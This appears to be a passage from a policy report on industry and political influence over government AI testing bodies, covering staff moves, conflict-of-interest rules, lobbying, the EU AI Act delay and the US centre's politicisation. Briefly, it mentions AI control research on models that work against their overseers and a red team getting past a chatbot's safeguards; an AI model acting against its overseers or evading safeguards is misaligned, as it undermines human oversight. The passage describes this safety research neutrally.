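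None of this shows how often staff move between the institutes and industry. AISI's *About* page says that the UK institute's technical staff bring experience from industry, universities and non-profits, but it doesn't give the number who have joined or left. A government issues a press release when its chief technology officer steps down, but a junior engineer who moves to Anthropic may only update her online profile. The table would look the same even if thirty engineers had left the institute and twenty of them had joined developers.

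Researchers could trace the careers of AI institute staff with fairly little work. Lucca and colleagues traced bank regulators through a professional networking site, and the AI institutes have far fewer people to trace. The resulting data would miss people who don't post their work history online, but it would be far better than a list of famous names.

### Pay and tours of duty

Staff below the senior leaders at the UK institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, The New York Times reported in May 2026. Technical staff get a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which the institute pays because ordinary civil service pay would be too low to compete. The employer's pension contribution is generous, at 28.97%, but applies only to the base salary. An engineer who earned £120,000, half of it as an allowance, would get about £17,400 a year towards her pension, half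 what she would get if the whole sum were base salary.

Many of the staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to the same report. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. It seems unlikely that a developer could buy the favor of such staff cheaply, since they have already given up high pay in the industry.

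But some of the staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay. Suppose an engineer could earn £1 million a year at a developer. Working at the institute for £145,000 a year would cost her about £1.7 million over two years and more than £25 million over a thirty-year career. She may be willing to give up that much money for two years but not for a whole career, and she may still care a good deal about what a developer will think of her when she leaves.

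"Tour of duty" is the staff's phrase and not necessarily a type of contract. The careers page mentions secondments and consulting contracts but gives no standard length of service. Irving served about two years, Leung about three years, Kelly one year and Reich nine months.

These staff are very different from the career officials in Skocpol's theory. A developer knows it will have to deal with a career official again. An engineer halfway through a two-year tour has less reason than a career official does to start a fight that will take three years to win. The successful bureau chiefs Carpenter describes also had decades to try out ideas and gain allies.

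Irving's essay partly supports Carpenter. Irving writes that the institute got results by working differently from the rest of government, and that those results earned it more freedom to keep doing so. But if ministers trusted the institute because they trusted Irving and Leung, the pair's successors will have to earn some of that trust again. Irving's and Leung's advisory roles should help, though an adviser can't do much of the daily work.

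Short service has advantages as well. Knowledge of how developers build models goes out of date quickly, so an institute that keeps hiring from them will know more than one whose experts left a lab ten years ago. Frequent turnover also gives testers less time to become friends with the developer's staff. The Forest Service moved its rangers every few years for much the same reason. However, rangers kept the same employer when they moved, whereas departing testers enter a job market in which the developers are the richest employers.

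### What Ian Hogarth did with his shares

The best-documented conflict of interest at any of the three bodies is Hogarth's. When he became chair in June 2023, he agreed terms with the most senior civil servant in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out those terms. The department decided that four of his investments fell directly within the new body's work: Anthropic, Stability AI, and two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera.

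Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the department had judged that company to be outside the body's work. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged not to profit personally from them.

Selling shares in a private company can take months, and Hogarth might have profited if the shares had risen in value while he was advising the government about AI. The terms therefore set the price as of June 2023, whenever the sale took place, so that he couldn't gain from anything that happened after his appointment, including anything the government did.

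This turned out to be expensive. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion in early 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it might soon be worth $900 billion. At those values, a stake worth $10,000 in early 2023 could have grown to as much as $2.25 million, though new shares issued to later investors would make the actual figure somewhat lower. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage, so it "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

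Under the terms, Hogarth also may not take part in procurement decisions about companies in which he has a financial interest, or pass on non-public information that he learns as chair. He remains a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, but stays out of its decisions about companies within the institute's field. He must also give up any direct economic interest in those companies, except where he is only a minority passive investor in a fund.

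These rules limit financial conflicts of interest well, but they do less to limit industry's influence on Hogarth's outlook, since he still works among technology investors and presumably hears their opinions every week. The exception for funds also means he could still have a small financial interest. But he gave up shares in a company shortly before its value rose sharply, which makes him a poor example of an official whom industry has bought.

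A public register covers Hogarth because he holds a public appointment. An engineer who comes to the institute from OpenAI or Anthropic may also own shares in her old employer, but the terms of his appointment don't apply to her. Her shares could easily be worth many times her government salary. It would help if the institutes published the rule they apply to such shares, even if they kept individual holdings private.

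### The conditions on Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic

Rishi Sunak, who created the UK institute as prime minister, later became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. He was never on the institute's staff, but his case shows how the British rules on later jobs work. Former ministers had to ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments for advice before accepting such a post, and the ministerial code required them to follow that advice. The committee's letter to Sunak is *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

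The committee first asked whether the job could be a reward. Sunak had never met Anthropic alone, though he had met its chief executive at a round table in May 2023. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, although some of his policies might have benefited Anthropic directly or indirectly.

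This test works better for an industry with hundreds of firms than for AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a decision about the whole sector may be worth nearly as much to each of them as a decision about that company alone. Nothing suggests that Sunak made policy with a job in mind, and he said he would give the pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. But a minister who did have a job in mind could help a future employer considerably without making any decision specifically about that company.

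The committee then set conditions. Sunak may never use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the government for Anthropic, use his contacts to help it, advise it on government contracts or start any contact with the government on its behalf. He could advise Anthropic only on strategy, the world economy and geopolitics, and only where this didn't conflict with his work as prime minister. Anthropic confirmed in writing that other staff would handle its dealings with the government.

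The time limits were strict, but they ran from when Sunak left office in July 2024, not from when he started the job. They ended after two years, in July 2026. The committee wrote to him in September 2025, so the limits covered at most about ten months of his work for Anthropic. The ban on using privileged information remains, and Parliament separately forbids its members to lobby for pay.

For two years after they leave, former EU staff must tell their old institution about any new job, and the institution can attach conditions or forbid the job if it conflicts with their recent work. British civil servants come under similar rules for up to two years after they leave. American law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job.

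None of these systems automatically stops a tester from joining a developer. Conditions like Sunak's would also restrict a tester much less than they restrict a former prime minister, because his contacts are a large part of what he could offer a company.

### Whether a tester's origin affects the findings

People who have worked for a developer know things that the institutes can't easily learn otherwise. The UK institute's researchers aren't told how companies train their most capable models, according to The New York Times. Someone who has led a research team at OpenAI or DeepMind can at least make informed guesses, and will know which questions the company would find awkward.

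A recruit may also have left because she disagreed with how developers work. Irving's stated reasons for joining the institute come close to this. He thought technical safety research was too slow, coordination among developers and the rest of society had too few resources, and governments had a large part to play. He criticizes the industry as a whole and doesn't describe a quarrel with DeepMind.

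When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do was better done at a developer, where he could get more access to advanced models. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He thinks comparative advantage, culture and some groupthink keep the developers' safety teams within a fairly narrow set of strategies.

Irving's account is first-hand evidence of something like Kwak's cultural capture in a man with no apparent financial motive. It also suggests that the effect can wear off. Irving says that when the institute began research on AI control, or limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its overseers, no developer had such protections in place. His colleagues had to invent simulated defences and attack those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. The former laboratory staff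 who helped to run the institute do not seem to have been limited to their old employers' way of thinking, since the institute worked on the problem before the laboratories had deployed a solution.

One scientist's memory of his own opinions is not evidence about the institute's test results. Neither Irving's essay nor The New York Times' report describes a finding that became harsher or more lenient because of where a tester had worked. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Davies's team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute has therefore found weaknesses in models from its leaders' former employers and from the company its chair once invested in.

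This is reasonable evidence against crude favouritism but much weaker evidence against a subtler kind, because a tester could describe the same fault as "serious" in one model's report and "notable" in another's. The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders can't compare the wording.

An institute could test whether staff who came from a developer are more lenient about that developer's faults. When a team finds a fault, one person who used to work for the developer and one who never did could rate its severity separately before discussing it. If former employees rated their old company's faults as less severe but did not do the same for other companies' faults, their past employment would be the likely reason. If the ratings matched across a few dozen faults, the institute could show its critics that evidence, which would be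 much more convincing than its leaders' good intentions.

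## Lobbying and the developers' control of information

Developers could influence an AI institute's work even if it hired only engineers who have never worked for a developer and never want to. Other people set the engineers' budget, write the law they work under and decide which models they may see, and a company can lobby those people without meeting an engineer.

### How a company can influence testers it never meets

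Suppose the forty engineers who tested the power-grid model want to examine its successor. The developer's lobbyists could persuade a parliamentary committee to halve the institute's budget, leaving twenty engineers to do the work of forty. Or they could ask for a small amendment that limits the institute to biological and chemical risks. The institute would then keep all forty engineers, but power grids would be outside its remit.

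The developer can also influence oversight without going through parliament. If it cuts the testers' access to a new model from three weeks to three days, they will finish fewer tests. Or it can hold a conference for ministers on the dangers of foreign models, after which the minister asks the institute to spend the year on those models.

None of the engineers has changed her mind, and the institute passes Trimberger's tests as easily as before. Cutting the institute's money, mandate or time with the model reduces its capacity. The conference affects its autonomy, because the developer has helped choose the institute's goals.

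Companies can use the same channels to strengthen a testing body. techUK and OpenAI both asked for larger budgets, so lobbying alone doesn't show whether a company wanted a stronger or a weaker institute.

### What policy experts and news reports describe

Kevin Wei and three co-authors asked policy experts which of these channels AI companies were using, and published the answers in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Nobody they approached worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each expert saw a table of possible mechanisms and said which mattered most.

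After agenda-setting, the experts most often named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, which came up in 13 interviews. Industry's influence on academic research came up in ten. A former congressional staffer explained that companies like to argue about technical details because they have the statistics and can produce more of them. A legislator who agrees to argue on those terms will probably lose.

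Nine interviews covered "information management", which mostly meant withholding information. For instance, OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models, and several companies would not say what data they trained on. Only one expert raised the opposite tactic, flooding officials with more material than they can read.

The experts worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none. Most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. The interviews took place before anyone was enforcing rules for general-purpose models, and showing the experts a list of mechanisms may have prompted some of their answers. The study is useful for deciding where to look for company influence, but it is weak evidence of how much influence companies have now.

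Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for such tactics in 100 news articles, using a list of 27 mechanisms they had drawn up. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private forum, and the other 75 articles were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits. Two people read each article separately, then met to settle their differences.

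They found 249 instances, most commonly attempts to shape public debate and attempts to evade existing law, such as copyright, privacy and antitrust rules. About half the articles also contained a justification for what the companies wanted, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had picked out but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Job moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The researchers had shared stories about industry influence, so their set can't show how common that influence is. The Reuters figure may be too low, because a private meeting that goes well for a company seldom makes the news.

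The readers also found the mechanisms hard to recognise. Before they conferred, the two had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and none in common in 35. Some items on the list, such as "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", describe ordinary corporate exaggeration and complaint. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how far capture occurs. Their catalogue of tactics is useful, but counting tactics doesn't show that any of them worked.

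### The evidence companies give to regulators

American agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments before they issue a rule. Companies might use this procedure to overwhelm officials with technical studies that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by counting the sources that commenters cited.

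The team collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. Removing very short comments and near-copies from mass campaigns left 2,664. The team used a language model to extract citations, then checked a sample of them by hand and found about 80% correct. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

Businesses cited less than every other group except private individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while one from a university had nearly ten. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

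Trade associations should be considered separately from individual businesses because they often represent the same firms. They cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did, and more than three times as many legal sources. A company may therefore leave the legal argument to its association and submit a short letter of its own.

Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Of all self-citations, 54.8% came from 38 commenters; ten of them were businesses and 13 were civil society groups.

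This is decent evidence that companies don't overwhelm regulators with research, at least in public. But the study left out reports attached to the comments, where a company might put its technical data. It also counted sources without assessing their value, and one unpublished test result from a developer could be more useful to an official than twenty citations. Tran and colleagues could not measure how the comments affected the agencies.

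These findings fit well with the interviews, in which nine of 17 experts mentioned withholding information and one mentioned flooding. The mill owners of 1933 had the same advantage, since they could keep their figures from Hugh Johnson's deputies.

Tran and colleagues think companies have a much larger advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress than in public comments. On testimony, they cite Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analysed how witnesses and senators talked about AI in six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024.

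### Spending on lobbying and elections

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic also reported about $3 million for 2025. Meta reported about $26 million, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI, and the reports don't divide the money by subject.

The number of lobbyists is another rough measure. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the number working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them.

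*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, estimates that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. The figures cover lobbying on every law that interests the industry, and the share that concerned AI is unknown.

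Election spending is much larger. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Birhane and colleagues mistakenly list these gifts as contributions to his campaign, which federal law forbids companies to make.

In August 2025 a political committee called Leading the Future launched with pledges of more than $100 million. The committee, whose backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes candidates who want strict rules for AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards. The AI industry is therefore funding both sides of some election campaigns, though not equally.

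These sums indicate how much companies care about policy, and they explain why a legislator might hesitate before writing a strict law. But they don't show what the money changed, because a committee may support a candidate who had already opposed regulation for years.

### The EU law that postponed the high-risk duties

Following one law from the first demands to the final text gives better evidence. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps steer a medical device. Most of these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. A revised version of the AI part became law the following July.

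DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the large American technology companies, had asked the EU to delay the duties until at least twelve months after it published the relevant technical standards. CCIA, another association, asked for a similar delay to the Act as a whole. Meta wanted the EU to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement altogether.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gave them part of this. The duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or twelve months after for systems built into regulated products. If the standards were late, the duties would begin anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the member states dropped the link to the standards and adopted those two dates, according to White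 & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for most high-risk uses and 12 months for systems built into products.

The final law gives industry a longer delay than it asked for if the standards are ready early, and a shorter one if they are late. If they are ready in October 2026, a company that sells hiring software would have had to comply from April 2027 under the Commission's version and from October 2027 at the earliest under DigitalEurope's. The final law starts the company's duties in December 2027. If the standards are ready only in October 2027, DigitalEurope's version would have given the company until at least October 2028, but the final law still starts its duties in December 2027.

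| Industry's request | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after standards appear (DigitalEurope) | Start them 6 or 12 months after standards are ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Pause implementation and enforcement of the Act (Meta) | No general pause | No general pause, and more supervisory powers for the AI Office |
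| Stop requiring companies to register systems they have judged not to be high-risk (Dot Europe, another trade association) | Remove the duty to register | Not among the main changes that White & Case list |

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared eight changes in the wider package with the industry's written demands. Seven of the eight closely matched the demands of large technology companies, according to The Good Lobby's summary, *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026). The original analysis attributes the eighth, on automated decisions, mostly to insurers. Five of the eight concern data protection and privacy, and those were still under negotiation when the AI part became law.

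The match on the delay is close and well documented, but the Commission also had its own reason to act. The standards setting out how companies should comply weren't ready, and many still weren't when the law passed. The EU's announcement of the deal, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, gives this as the reason for the postponement. An official who had never spoken to a lobbyist might easily have favored a delay on the same grounds.

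Others also wanted the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Trump administration also pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules. Even if outside pressure caused the delay, the decisive pressure may not have come from Google and Meta.

The campaigners' method also makes a match likely, because they started with changes the Commission had proposed and looked for companies that had asked for them. A fairer test would start with everything the companies had asked for and count how much they got. Meta's request for a general pause would then count as a failure, and so might the request to end registration, though a law firm's summary can leave things out.

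The final law also contains provisions that were not on the technology companies' list. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It extends the AI Office's supervision to some systems that developers build on their own models and to AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The postponement did not affect the duties of frontier developers, which the Office began to enforce in August as planned.

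Documents from inside the Commission would help settle how much the lobbying mattered. If officials drafted a delay because the standards were late, before industry asked for one, the lobbying probably made little difference. If an early draft kept the original dates and the delay appeared after a round of meetings with DigitalEurope, without any new information about the standards, the case that lobbying influenced the decision would be much stronger. So far, the record shows that companies asked for a delay and got one on somewhat different terms, and that the delay had a public justification they hadn't invented.

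Parliament and the member states, not the AI Office's testers, decided what the law would require and when, so lobbyists could change the Office's work without approaching its staff.

### Why a developer might support regulation

Companies sometimes support oversight as well as asking for delays. OpenAI has urged the US government to give its testing centre more money, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. One explanation is that this support is sincere. Their executives have said for years that AI could be dangerous, and one expert told Wei and his co-authors that some companies could truly want public safety to be a priority.

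A second explanation is that a weak rule can keep out a strict one. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI suggested that developers work voluntarily with a reshaped version of the US centre and get relief from state AI laws in return. A better-funded centre would help OpenAI in that arrangement, because Congress is more likely to set aside California's law if a competent federal agency already seems to be doing the job.

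Companies may also want an advantage over their rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for one technology tend to entrench the firms that already dominate it. Each large firm gains a lot from a favourable rule, while most other people lose too little to notice. Large firms therefore have more reason to help write the rule, and regulators who don't understand the technology need their help. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as fraud and negligence law, which courts apply to everyone.

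People who follow AI policy offer less support for this. Only three of the 17 interviews covered the use of rules against competitors. One economist thought such barriers pointless because a single training run might cost a billion dollars, which already keeps most rivals out. A former congressional staffer described a milder version, in which a company asks for a law requiring what it already does, so that it avoids new costs and its competitors have to catch up.

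These motives can lead a company to support the same bill, but they predict different behaviour. A developer that is mainly worried about danger should support rules that restrict it, including rules that let a regulator hold back its next model. It should also say the same thing in private as in public, which many companies do not, according to reporting collected by Wei and his co-authors. A developer that mainly wants to prevent stricter law should lose interest once a bill no longer overrides state law. One that wants an advantage over competitors should oppose exemptions for small firms.

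SB 53 is evidence against the third motive, at least for Anthropic. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it burdens Anthropic and spares most of the start-ups that might challenge it. The law doesn't help distinguish the first motive from the milder kind of self-interest, because Anthropic already published safety plans. The company argued that the law would stop developers from abandoning such practices under competitive pressure, which would have both public and commercial benefits.

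OpenAI's proposals fit the second motive best, since they tied the voluntary testing to relief from state law. Its request for more funding could still be sincere, because a company can believe that government testing is useful and also want it to replace something stricter. A bill in Congress that tripled the centre's budget, left state laws alone and let the centre delay a release would be a clearer test. A developer that supported it would be hard to accuse of using the centre to avoid stricter rules.

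### What voluntary testing agreements leave to the developer

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US centre test major new models before and after their release. Such an agreement gives government testers access that a subscription wouldn't, but it leaves most of the important choices to the developer.

The developer decides when testing starts. If testers receive a model on Monday and it goes on sale on Thursday, they have time to find a fault but probably not to find out how bad it is. The US and UK institutes warned in their 2024 joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had tested it with limited time and resources. Sometimes testers get a model too late to affect its release. Google later confirmed to TIME that it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK institute only after releasing it in March 2025.

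The developer also decides what outside testers can examine. Testers usually give the model questions or tasks and study what it does. They may never see the training data or the developer's record of what went wrong in internal tests. If a tester knew that the model had already broken into a simulated power station in one of those tests, she would know where to start. Without that record, she may spend her four days of testing on something else. These gaps are another reason not to treat a clean result as proof that the model is safe.

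A developer can also withdraw cooperation by keeping its next model to itself, helping less with the tests or objecting to publication. It doesn't have to threaten any of this to influence a tester. If she knows that publicly calling a fault "critical" might end her institute's access to the next model, she has a reason to choose a milder word, even if she has no personal ties to the company and wants nothing from it. She may even think the milder word is better for the public, since an institute without access can't find the next fault.

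Developers do, however, have reasons to stay in a voluntary testing arrangement. Government testers find faults for them at no charge, and leaving would attract attention, especially if competitors remained. A company that wants to avoid binding law also needs the arrangement to look as if it works. These reasons give an institute some bargaining power, but it depends on people noticing when a developer stops cooperating.

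An institute could publish a short record for every major model, listing when it received the model, when the model was released, how much access it had, and what it asked for but didn't get. The developer could still refuse requests, but its refusals would be public. A legal right to information would do more, because a developer that withheld information would then face consequences, as a drug company does when it withholds data from the FDA. The EU AI Office can fine a developer that gives incomplete answers, although the office still has to know what to ask.

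### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Legal power doesn't guarantee that a regulator will learn what it needs to know. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse to certify any aircraft, but it approved the Boeing 737 MAX without understanding the software that helped cause two crashes. The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people.

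The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checking, because it could never hire enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner. It once appointed these employees individually, and they reported to FAA staff. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees did work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

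The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor was wrong.

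Key FAA engineers didn't know about the larger limit because the safety assessment they had received described the earlier version. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and had been too little involved to assess it independently. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

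The Boeing employees who worked for the FAA were also in an awkward position, because they had the skill to find problems but Boeing, which wanted the aircraft finished, paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Lobbying had helped create this system. Aviation companies wanted more delegation because it was faster, and Congress repeatedly told the FAA to expand it, most recently in a law signed about three weeks before the Lion Air crash. That law came too late to affect the MAX's certification. The FAA also had a legitimate reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best.

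The comparison with AI isn't exact. Testers at the UK and US institutes work for the government, and developers don't choose them. But developers do most of the testing of their own models, with their own staff, and decide which results to pass on. The institutes examine only part of what the developer has examined, and unlike the FAA, they can't refuse to approve the product.

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before its release, so customers may not get the version that was tested. The closest parallel is Boeing's change to MCAS after the FAA had read about the system. In 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them, and gave the agency more control over which company employees could act on its behalf. A voluntary AI agreement could include a similar disclosure requirement, with the developer reporting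 every significant change made since the test, but the testers would still depend on the developer to decide which changes are significant.

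## Political control of the technical bodies

Keeping an AI institute's engineers away from industry doesn't protect them from the minister in charge of the institute. A developer that wants the institute's budget cut has to persuade someone in government, but the minister may be able to cut it herself. She can also replace the director, choose which models the engineers test, and refuse to publish their report.

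Insulating a technical body from politicians doesn't prevent industry from influencing it either. Politicians have little control over the budget and staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but the banks it serves and helps to supervise elect two-thirds of its directors. By contrast, the US centre's first leaders came mostly from government and universities, but political appointees can overrule everyone who works there.

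Political control can also restore industry's influence. Suppose none of the forty engineers has ties to the developer of the power-grid model, but the minister's AI adviser, who approves every report before publication, used to run a fund that invested in the developer. Without asking anyone to lie, he has the pages on power grids removed because he thinks they will alarm people needlessly. The engineers still pass both of Trimberger's tests, but someone with industry ties has decided what the public may read about their work.

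### A centre without a statute

The Commerce Department created the US centre on President Biden's instructions, and Congress played no part. Transformer notes that no law sets out the centre's duties, which in theory include coordinating other agencies' work on AI risks. The next president could therefore change those duties by instruction too.

The first change came in June 2025, when the Trump administration removed "Safety" from the centre's name. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said the centre would now evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

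The Next Web calls this more than a cosmetic change. It changed the centre's intended purpose, but perhaps not its engineers' daily work. Two unnamed sources told Transformer in 2026 that the centre was still testing and researching frontier models as it had under Biden.

### Collin Burns's removal

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and more recently at Anthropic, became the centre's director. He held the post for four days. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

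Accounts of what happened differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials thought the feud with Anthropic was the reason. The Commerce Department's account, as reported in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), is that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else. An official said only that it had decided to "move in a different direction".

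The claim that Anthropic was the reason rests on unnamed officials, though several news organisations reported it and the public quarrel makes it plausible.

The administration doesn't seem to have applied Trimberger's first test, which Burns fails, to anyone else. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was still at the centre that summer, and the White House took advice on AI from technology investors. Someone who worries about industry influence might still welcome Burns's removal, because the centre would have had to judge his former employer's models. But if the objection was to one company that had defied the Pentagon, removing him made the centre less independent of politicians and did little to protect it from industry influence.

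It may also affect later directors. A candidate who knows that Burns lost the job over an old employer will hesitate to publish something that helps a company the president dislikes or hurts one he likes.

### The halt to published assessments

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The centre was already doing similar tests, and some officials complained that the order had given its work to a new group.

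The centre then stopped publishing its assessments of models. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop while the government put the order into effect. The halt itself is easier to check, and AP found in November that the assessments had not resumed. Officials had also made the centre take down an announcement in May about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

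There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a report that explains how a model broke into a bank could help someone else do the same. But the centre had also published comparisons of American and Chinese models that helped businesses choose between them, such as its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made this point to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026). He supported a larger role for the NSA but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". In August, according to AP, Congress was asking about the missing reports.

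The administration has kept other parts of the system secret. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders couldn't read the test results or the rules for the tests.

### The reporting line to the White House

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July. A Commerce official then called his appointment temporary, but the department's April announcement had named him the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership.

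Control of the centre was meanwhile moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, apparently around the time of Burns's removal. If so, the Commerce Department itself gave up some of its control over the centre.

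AP described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same plan at different stages. Neither names a source, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

An informal reporting line is harder for Congress to oversee than an official transfer. If a transfer order puts the centre under the science adviser, a congressional committee can summon him and ask why a report is late. If his office just phones the engineers twice a week, he can say the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and the department can say it was only following the White House's wishes.

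### Investors and security officials

For the first part of Trump's second term, his main advisers on AI were two venture capitalists. David Sacks, the AI "czar", had co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI. He had also been a Twitter executive and advised Elon Musk when Musk bought the company, according to NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026). AP notes that their expertise was in technology investment, not in evaluating AI models. Both men would fail Trimberger's first test if it were applied to the people who supervise the testers.

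Both gave up these jobs in 2026, but Sacks moved to the president's council of science and technology advisers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that National Economic Council official Ryan Baasch was said to be continuing their work inside the White House, where he had already pushed to override state AI laws.

In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a former chairman of the SEC and a former federal prosecutor, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". The force answers to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced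 models and the dangers of too much regulation. Its reported charter also covers whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches.

Hindustan Times lists three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Michael is a former Uber executive, and Kupor was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a backer of the political committee that opposes strict AI rules. Sacks is an outside participant. Several people with technology-industry backgrounds are therefore helping to decide what the government should do about AI, whatever the backgrounds of the engineers at the centre.

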